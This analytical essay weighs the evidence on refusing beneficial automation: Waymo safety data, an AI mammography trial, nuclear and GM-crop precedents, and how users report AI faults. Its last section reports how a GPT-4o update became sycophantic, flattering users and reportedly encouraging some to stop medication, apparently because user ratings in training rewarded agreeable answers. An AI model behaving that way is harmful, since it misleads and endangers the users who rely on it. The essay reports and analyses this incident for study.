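The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis and publishes their mileage. The most careful comparison with human drivers is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They work for Waymo, but the journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted the study after peer review, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

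Scanlon and colleagues counted the crashes Waymo reported to the federal government over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For human drivers, they combined police records from the same counties with hourly traffic data. The hour matters because people crash two to six times as often as average between midnight and 4 a.m., when Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

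| Crashes that involve | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag going off | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The first row amounts to 359 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

Outside researchers found a smaller but still large benefit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Companies must report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million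 miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of this study. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are aboard. Empty cars can't explain the 68%, though, since that figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

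Empty driving reduces the safety benefit per trip. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so each mile with a rider takes about 1.9 miles of driving. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Multiplying Waymo's rate by 1.9 gives about 1.3 per million miles with a rider, still roughly 66% lower than for someone who drives their own car straight to their destination. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover different places and dates.

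### Frightened drivers, willing riders and hostile councils

In the American Automobile Association's 2025 survey, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. Yet Waymo provided 15 million rides that year, more than triple its 2024 total, and was providing over 400,000 a week by February 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. It now operates in 15 American cities, and in September 2026 it gave 1.53 million rides in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier. A taxi company can grow quickly even if most people would rather not ride with it, because it needs only the minority who will.

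Opponents have more effect when they go through local government. Waymo stayed out of New York City because the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions opposed it (Popa, *New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026). The Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance on driverless taxis, but the mayor vetoed it (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). The ordinance required a human monitor in each car (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). San Diego's council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026).

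These campaigns mix several motives. Driverless taxis had been getting in the way of emergency crews in the months before San Diego's vote, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026). In Cambridge, Massachusetts, opponents warned a committee about economic and safety risks, and drivers' unions held a rally (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). A union member may want the cars kept out even while believing they are safe.

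Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a city that keeps out a fleet expected to drive 10 million miles a year would have roughly 31 more injury crashes annually, two of them serious. This assumes that the record would hold there and that Waymo's miles would replace average human driving, which they may not. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi drivers, and a passenger who would otherwise have taken the subway gets no safety benefit from a car. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport riders.

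### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

In their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a model to compare a policy that allows driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that require them to be 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, which varied how fast the cars improved and spread, the 10% policy nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term. In some scenarios the difference was more than half a million American lives.

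Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers take over a tenth of its driving. They save 100 lives a year. If the cars improve with experience and are 50% safer after five years, they save 500 lives a year from then on, for a total of 3,000 over the decade. A country that waits ten years for better cars saves nobody during the wait. When it finally allows them, it also has to build a fleet and a customer base from nothing.

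Waymo expanded in stages, so nobody had to make quite this choice between 10% and 75%. By its own count, its cars now have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That passes the stricter of RAND's thresholds, 75%, on injuries, so a city that still refuses the cars can't justify this by saying it is waiting for one that meets that threshold.

RAND's model counts deaths, however, and Waymo itself says fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. Americans suffer about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, RAND researchers calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, and any death increases the required distance.

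RAND's permissive rule would also be hard to apply to Waymo's rivals. They don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates, which may well be higher. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors later closed the business. Early deployment saves lives in the model partly because the cars keep improving as they drive on the road, and a company that loses its permit can't improve its cars this way.

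People also seem to demand more of a machine than of a human driver. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that for self-driving cars, "Being a lot safer than people is not going to be enough." The Governors Highway Safety Association complains of the same double standard in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Streetsblog USA answers that the human record is a terrible standard. That is a good argument for better buses, but it is a weak reason to keep human drivers in the meantime.

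### An AI reader for mammograms

Medical researchers can run randomised trials, which are stronger evidence than comparisons of crash rates. In one of the largest, MASAI, Hernström, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

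In results published in 2025, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, or about 140 more for every 100,000 women screened. They also did 44% less reading, and false alarms were about as common in both groups. Finding more cancers doesn't always help, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that were diagnosed between screenings. Those results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

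In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI as a replacement for doctors. Having a radiologist involved may matter a great deal to patients. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments. In one, about 40% of students offered a free stress assessment signed up when a human would do it, and about 27% when a computer would. In others, people would pay less for an automated provider, and they gave less weight to a provider's accuracy when the choice involved a machine.

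Longoni and colleagues favour "uniqueness neglect" as the explanation, meaning people believe a machine will treat them as an average case and miss what is different about them. Several results fit this explanation. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more. Resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when they asked people to choose for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

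The belief that software overlooks what is unique about a patient, called uniqueness neglect, is often wrong, since software can weigh more details about a patient than a hurried doctor does. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found a related error: people thought they understood a doctor's diagnostic reasoning better than an algorithm's, but when they tried to explain the doctor's reasoning, they found they understood it less well than they had thought. Still, resistance vanished under a condition close to MASAI's design. A hospital could get most of the benefit MASAI found without asking any patient to give up a human decision, so much of what is lost through refusal in screening is avoidable.

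### A duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, the legal scholar Lobel (2024) argues that legislators have written many rules that restrict AI or require a human in the decision, but almost none that require AI where it does better. She proposes both a right to demand AI and a duty to deploy it "when it outperforms human-based action", with a ban on human intervention in some cases. She would also treat safety and jobs as separate questions. In her view, if driverless trucks are safer, society should let them drive and help the truckers with retraining and social support.

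Lobel cites aviation as a precedent. Airliners may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Passengers accept this, and Lobel thinks they could learn to accept driverless cars too. But airliners still have pilots in the cockpit, so the precedent supports a duty to use the machine more strongly than it supports a ban on human intervention.

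Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on six points: performance, the ability to serve more people, how well their decisions can be explained, how easily their failures can be traced, how much they can improve, and who is liable. Waymo does very well on performance, at least on city streets, and well on tracing failures, because its sensors record even minor collisions. But mileage data from other companies is missing, so present data can't justify a general duty to use driverless cars.

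There is less evidence that driverless taxis would serve more people. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A city that required driverless taxis might therefore struggle to find anyone willing to supply them everywhere. A company can improve its whole fleet at once by correcting a fault, but every car has that fault until it does.

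Lobel doesn't say how to weigh the six points when they conflict, or how far AI must outperform people before using it becomes a duty rather than an option. Anyone imposing such a duty would also have to specify which system it covers, since Waymo's record can't be used to judge Tesla's software, and what happens when the developer changes that system. Her proposed right to demand AI is much easier to defend. A patient who gets an AI second opinion doesn't prevent another from declining one, whereas a duty to use AI with a ban on human intervention removes the choice for both.

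She also argues against a general right to know that a decision came from AI, because disclosure can feed irrational distrust. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her case. If machines have earned trust through their record, people need to know when they are dealing with one to learn from that record.

### When a good average misleads

An AI system can be more accurate than doctors on average but less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose doctors miss 8% of cancers in every group, while an AI system misses 4% in nine-tenths of patients and 14% in the remaining tenth. The system misses 5% overall, so requiring its use would save lives but make screening worse for one patient in ten. The sensible policy is to keep the doctor for that group, but a hospital can do so only if somebody has measured the system's errors group by group. MASAI didn't record the women's race or ethnicity,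 so it can't show whether women of different races and ethnicities benefited equally.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human rate, but its front-to-rear crashes only 48% below. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, a type of crash that falls by more than the total shrinks as a share of all crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so their share grew to about half of Waymo's injury crashes, while they would make up about a sixth of human drivers'. The unevenness is fairly harmless here, since Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than people do, according to Teoh and colleagues, and most of the front-to-rear crashes involve someone else running into them.

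The more serious problem is that a record may not transfer to new conditions. Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets in cities with little snow. The company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, and on November 11, 2026 California barred its cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, but the state said such incursions kept happening despite earlier corrections. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in California.

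A court or council that had relied on driverless cars' record on streets to make them compulsory everywhere would have been wrong about freeways. But California's response gives little support to general distrust. The regulator stopped one use, for a stated reason, and left the cars on the streets where they have done well. Waymo can return to freeways once it proves that its cars handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely.

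The sepsis tool that failed in real hospitals showed that medical trials have the same weakness. MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. A clinic with older machines and a single overworked doctor might do better with the AI than the MASAI radiologists did, or much worse.

### Wanting a human to decide

Some people would still want a person to decide about them even if perfect evidence showed that a machine makes fewer errors. A patient may want to hear bad news from someone who will also die one day. A defendant may want to be heard by someone who could be moved by what they hear and who has to answer for the sentence.

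In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found the case for a right to be judged by a human instead of a machine unconvincing. Human officials are often opaque and biased too, and many people whose cases they decide get only a few minutes of a stranger's attention. Huq suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better.

Huq's criticism is strong when people want a human to decide because they expect fairness or a proper hearing, since they may get neither. It is weaker when they value the relationship itself. In practice, the choice should depend on who bears the risk. A woman who insists that only radiologists read her mammogram mostly takes the risk on herself, and there is little reason to override her. A driver who insists on driving puts pedestrians and others at risk, and his preference for human control is a poor justification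 for that. Sentencing is harder than either case because the defendant who wants a human judge and the possible victims of a wrong forecast both have good claims.

### Who bears the cost of delay

When people refuse self-driving cars, much of the harm falls on others who had no part in the choice. According to Waymo's figures to June 2026, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers and 86% fewer with cyclists. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that more than half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. People who walk home late from work are therefore among those who lose most when a city keeps the cars out, and the council members who vote on it may rarely be in that group.

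In medicine, the harm from refusing AI depends on what the patient gets instead. A Swedish woman whose clinic refuses AI still has two radiologists to read her scan. Elsewhere there may be no radiologist, and the World Health Organization projects a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. It has already responded in one area, recommending since 2021 that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in screening for tuberculosis, a disease most common where radiologists are scarce.

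MASAI's 44% saving in reading time would let the same radiologists screen nearly 1.8 times as many women. That might shorten waits in a rich country, and it could make a screening programme possible in a poor one. Usually nobody has tested the software in poor countries, where patients and machines differ from those in the trials. This is a stronger reason to run trials there soon than to withhold the software until they are complete, because an AI reader that is worse than a Swedish radiologist can still be much better than no reader.

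## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops as precedents

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops have faced decades of public refusal, while driverless taxis and AI mammogram readers are too new to show its long-term effects. Both sides of the AI debate cite the two older technologies. The libertarian magazine Reason warns that a "techlash" could do to AI what the anti-nuclear movement did to American reactors. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) contrasts nuclear power, where protest helped to slow adoption, with futile backlashes such as the Luddites'.

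### How protest became delay

Opponents of nuclear power could fight a plant's licence, sue, or press for stricter rules while it was half built, all without persuading anyone to use less electricity. Delay hurts nuclear plants more than most other power plants because construction makes up 60–80% of the cost of their electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). If a company has borrowed $2 billion at 10% for an unfinished plant, each year of delay adds $200 million in interest before the plant sells any electricity.

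American regulators had 21 guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. They applied many changes to plants already under construction, so workers had to tear out finished work. In the Calvert Cliffs case, a court also ruled that every new plant needed an environmental review. The minimum time to build a plant rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s, and some plants took far longer. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* cites Shoreham in New York, which took 12 years and cost $4.2 billion, and Diablo Canyon in California, which took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion.

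In Germany, protesters gathered at proposed nuclear plants in the 1970s, and their movement helped to found the Green party, which entered a governing coalition in 1998. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested in the streets. Within months the government had closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors and restored the 2022 deadline for the rest.

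### Opposition or cost?

American nuclear power had economic problems apart from public opposition. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that American utilities made about 40% of their reactor cancellations before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, interest rates peaked at around 20%, and utilities had far more generating capacity than they needed. The accident therefore wasn't the main cause of the cancellations, but public opposition could still have contributed, since the anti-nuclear movement began well before 1979.

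*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses construction accounts to explain why plants became more expensive. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration accounted for 72% of the cost increase for one standard design. Stricter rules explain some of that, and so does bad management, which left workers waiting for tools and materials. For the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, the paper attributes roughly 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff directly interfering with construction. The Institute for Progress presents 30% as a minimum for regulation's share of the increase in whole plants' costs, but the analysis behind that figure covered only 3–4% of a plant's total cost.

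Regulation is also an imperfect measure of opposition, because some rules came from engineers' discoveries. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) comes closer to isolating opposition by comparing nuclear plants with coal plants, which attracted much less protest. In American states with more pro-environmental politics, nuclear plants cost more to build but coal plants didn't. High local wages are an unlikely explanation, because they would probably have raised the cost of both. The result is only suggestive, but it fits the view that opposition itself made nuclear plants more expensive.

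The evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study of 34 countries, found that growth in the number of working reactors dropped sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mostly in democracies. But no American utility had ordered a reactor since 1978, so growth in the country with the most reactors would have stopped around then anyway. IIIEE's *Why is nuclear power not used in more countries* offers another explanation, that by the 1990s few large, rich countries with fast-growing electricity demand had yet to adopt nuclear power.

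Makarin and colleagues also found that the industry's rivals used public fear. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but did not talk more about health or clean water. Public aversion may therefore have had more effect because coal and oil interests stood to gain from it.

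### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany is a cleaner case, because the government closed working reactors for political reasons. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used machine learning to predict each German power plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The cost to society came to €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

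An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gives more detail for the years up to 2017. Nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would have been without the phase-out. Annual output from hard coal was 28.5 terawatt-hours higher, net imports rose by 10.2 and output from gas by 8.3. Based on the plants' reported emissions, the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. A second estimate of the damage from these deaths, based on air-quality monitors near the plants, was about half as large. The earlier version's estimate of the total cost, $12 billion a year, is above the published range.

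The phase-out also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident. At a cost of €3 billion a year, it would break even if it prevented one accident per century that did €300 billion of damage. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

Yet 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people remember Chernobyl vividly, while deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

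### Did opposition make reactors safer?

Some of the rules that slowed construction dealt with real dangers. The Institute for Progress, a critic of the regulations, says nobody considered earthquakes when designing nuclear plants until a company proposed one near California's San Andreas fault. In *Would a carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy*, the Cato Institute also sees some justification for rules based on experience, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator adopted tougher standards for inspections and for training operators, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. After Chernobyl, countries installed faster shutdown systems, GZERO Media (2026) reports.

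Regulators became stronger, but accidents prompted many of these changes, and it is hard to tell how much public pressure added. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the strictness of nuclear regulation to public outcry.

Opposition may also have made the reactors in use more dangerous. According to Makarin and colleagues, older designs suffer serious core damage about 1,000 times per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 3 to 60 times for newer ones. Democracies that stopped building new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement. After Chernobyl, the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries, and so did the predicted risk of accidents. Having fewer reactors also means fewer that can melt down, but Makarin and colleagues couldn't measure that benefit, so the overall effect on safety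 is unknown.

### How British supermarkets dropped GM food

Public refusal of GM food in Britain took effect through supermarkets. Wallace (2017), of the campaign group GeneWatch, writes that protests against GM soya imports began in 1996, with campaigners putting their own labels on supermarket products and handing out leaflets. In 1998 Iceland became the first supermarket chain to ban GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and other large chains followed in 1999. The Independent reported that Tesco, the biggest chain, announced its policy change hours after a government minister had defended GM food.

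The supermarkets gave up little. Only about 1% of Tesco's own-label products, more than 150 out of 20,000, contained modified soya or maize. Iceland's founder admits in *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns* (Walker, 2019) that the policy boosted sales, though he insists that he acted on principle.

Governments reinforced the retailers' decisions. The British government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow GM crops commercially until large farm trials had examined their effects on wildlife. European governments held up approvals of new GM products from the late 1990s until 2004, when stricter labelling rules came into force.

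The refusal was never complete. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* notes that shops kept selling cooking oil made from GM soya. Distributors said sales didn't change when the oil had to carry a GM label, and one shopkeeper who sold it had no idea what GM meant. Retailers had also promised not to sell pork or poultry from animals raised on GM feed. They kept that promise for about a decade, until Asda became the first leading supermarket to drop it for poultry and eggs.

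### The price of delaying Golden Rice

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by opposition to GM crops concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They also modelled the government's choice between approving the rice at once and waiting to learn whether it has serious drawbacks, which means losing health benefits for as long as it waits. In this model, India's delay makes sense only if officials thought approval would carry costs of at least $199 million a year. That figure measures the political and other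 costs officials seemed to fear, not any estimated harm from the rice.

The estimate of lost life assumes that farmers could have started planting Golden Rice in 2002. Critics objected that the rice wasn't ready and that there were other ways to provide vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation was one reason it wasn't ready, because the rules made it very expensive to develop several versions at once. They add that the alternatives are costly and hadn't solved vitamin A deficiency in South Asia.

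Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rice would have been ready in 2002 under lighter rules. If it had not been ready until 2007, the loss over the decade would probably be less than half as large, because in the model farmers adopt the seed gradually and most of the benefit comes in later years. People often leave this uncertainty out of public argument. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* puts the loss at 1,424,000 life years and describes the rice as ready except for regulatory approval.

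### Fear, risk and displacement

In both cases, aversion depended more on what people could see than on the actual danger. Germans closed reactors and burned more coal, which kills more people but less visibly. British shoppers rejected GM ingredients in ready meals but kept buying GM cooking oil. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine itself gets more than half its electricity from nuclear plants.

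Aversion to a technology can last for decades, but events can change it. American support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, to 44% in 2016. Axios reports that AI's demand for electricity has since helped revive interest in nuclear power.

Some of the activity moved elsewhere. Germany imported more electricity, and new reactors were built mainly outside democracies. A reader of *Efficacy of AI activism* points out that Europe never fully shut out GM crops, since it imports many GM products and grows one GM crop. A country that refuses AI might likewise buy AI-based services from abroad.

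People did use part of the delay. Britain's farm trials are the clearest example, because the government tied the pause to a specific question about wildlife and the industry agreed to wait for the answer.

It is uncertain whether AI will face opposition as strong as nuclear power and GM crops did. In a preliminary Twitter poll, 1,106 people estimated the chance of a strong, organised backlash against AI within 20 years, and about 69% put it above 20%. Only about 1% of the pollster's followers voted, so the result can't be taken to represent public opinion. The pollster had in mind movements such as Black Lives Matter, MeToo and the campaigns against GM food and vaccines, which made some accepted behaviour shameful. AI researchers could face a similar stigma. But the pollster didn't ask whether a backlash would slow AI down, and one reader thought most of these movements were more interesting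 for how they had failed.

### Where the analogy fails

Opponents of nuclear power and GM food could concentrate on a few decisions, because a nuclear plant needs a site, a licence and years of construction, and GM food reached British shoppers through a handful of supermarket chains. By contrast, someone can consult a chatbot at home without a neighbour, a regulator or a shopkeeper knowing. Data centres are visible, and Daily Friend's *The AI backlash in the West is growing and China is thrilled* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that 71% of Americans would oppose one nearby, 18 points more than would oppose a nuclear plant. But blocking a data centre in one town doesn't stop its residents from using AI that runs in another.

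Building a second reactor costs about as much as building the first, and often more, but anyone can copy a downloadable AI model at almost no cost. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop a technology from spreading once it exists. Opposition to AI would therefore affect future models more than those already in use.

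People who refuse AI can also give up more than those who rejected nuclear power or modified crops. German households got the same electricity from coal as from uranium, and Tesco's customers could buy much the same meals without modified soya. A student or programmer who stops using AI loses a tool they may use every day, so a boycott of AI would be harder to sustain.

The analogy with nuclear power works best for training frontier models, which takes huge amounts of computing power and electricity that only a few companies can afford. A government could license this training much as it licenses reactors.

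## Sceptical users as a way of finding errors

Opponents of nuclear power and GM food mostly refused the product or got others to block it. Distrustful people who keep using AI might make it safer without delaying anything. They may check its output more carefully, find mistakes that the developer's tests missed, and complain until somebody fixes them. If so, millions of people would check less carefully if the public became more trusting, and more mistakes would go unfixed.

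### From a mistake to a repair

For a user to get a fault fixed, several things have to happen in turn. The user must meet the error, check the output, recognise the fault and report it, and then somebody who can fix it must act. Let N be the number of people who meet the error, c the share of them who check, d the share of checkers who recognise the fault, and r the share of those who report it. If users act independently, the chance of at least one report is

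1 − (1 − cdr)^N.

Suppose an error reaches 100,000 people, a fifth of those who check recognise it (d = 0.2), and one in a hundred of those report it (r = 0.01). If 5% of users check, the developer can expect ten reports and is almost certain to get at least one. If users grow more trusting and only 0.5% check, the developer can expect one report and has a 63% chance of getting any. These rates are invented, but the example illustrates that checking matters most when few reports are expected.

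| People who meet the error | Chance of a report if 5% check | Chance of a report if 0.5% check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

Wary users do little to help find errors when a fault is common and the product is popular. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that affected one user in 5,000 would have reached 100,000 people. Wariness matters more for rare faults and for products with few users, such as a program that only a few hospitals use.

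The share of users who check matters more when one report isn't enough, since a developer that receives many complaints may ignore a single odd one. If the developer acts only after five similar reports, the chance of action in the example is 97% when 5% of users check and less than 1% when 0.5% do.

The formula assumes that users notice the fault independently of each other, but people share blind spots. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no user can recognise the fault, and that otherwise 40% of checkers recognise it. The average d is still 0.2, and with 5% checking the developer can still expect ten reports. But the chance of getting any reports is now only 50%, and another million users wouldn't raise it. Users can also help each other. Once somebody complains in public, others know what to look for, and both c and d rise.

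### What ordinary users have caught

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this kind of fault-finding "everyday algorithm auditing" in their paper of that title. They collected 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour by an algorithm during ordinary use, and examined four in depth.

One of the four concerned the software that Twitter used to crop photos. In September 2020 a user posted a picture of a video call, with the user on one side and a Black colleague on the other. Twitter's preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin, and swapping the two sides made no difference. Other people then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, so the next test swapped the ties, and the preview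 still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. After the outcry it promised to rely on the software less and give users more control.

The value of d depends a great deal on who is looking, because users can find errors that professional testers miss by drawing on knowledge the testers lack. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in an image-captioning system. The team learned from users only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

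The other three cases show how much can go wrong after a user notices a fault. In January 2019 a user noticed the same Twitter software cropping out the heads of two women but not those of two men. Few people joined in, and nothing came of it. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. They could demonstrate the fault, but they had no way to talk to each other on the site and got little publicity. The company did eventually lower the minimum to 1. Business owners on Yelp suspected the site of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They got plenty of publicity and filed many lawsuits, but never proved their claim. The number of complaints is evidently a poor guide to whether they are justified.

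These cases can't show how often users catch faults. Shen and colleagues started from cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more, so they would have missed most faults that users saw and nobody took up. The cases are also weak evidence that general distrust helps users find errors, since most of the people who started these investigations came across the problem by accident. The Twitter user had some reason to be suspicious, but only of one particular kind of failure, because they had just been posting about how Zoom, the video-call service, failed to recognise the colleague's face.

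The best-known case involving a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), users posted online that the model had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories, and some also found it worse at quantitative tasks. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

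OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing had not stopped the release. The standard test results were good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, however, and OpenAI followed their response and released it.

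Users caught a fault that the tests had missed, but other users had helped to cause it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes these ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial users then approved of the result. Flattery is an example of a shared blind spot, because the person receiving it is badly placed to object. It may be easier to see in a stranger's conversation, which could be one reason the fault became obvious once people posted their chats.

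Dai and colleagues also think that luck played a part. Sycophancy seemed to affect everyone, and it made for funny or shocking posts that spread quickly. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing friends and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over long exchanges with ChatGPT, and many of these cases had begun weeks before the update. National magazines picked up the accounts, but they led to nothing as quick or decisive as the withdrawal of the update. The problem was also harder to fix, because restoring the previous model wouldn't solve it.

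### Where complaints go

A user who notices a fault also needs a way to report it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) looked at 32 AI products that ask users for feedback. Common problems were that users could not easily find the feedback tool or understand its terms, and saw little benefit in filling it in. A thumbs-down button is easier to use, but it doesn't show the developer what went wrong.

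Experts have trouble reporting flaws in AI too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 specialists. Many AI researchers didn't know that they could report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic, or which channel to use. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and the forms have between seven and 53 fields. A flaw may affect several companies' models at once, but recipients rarely pass reports on, so the person who found it has to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues judge that AI is decades behind ordinary software in how flaws are reported.

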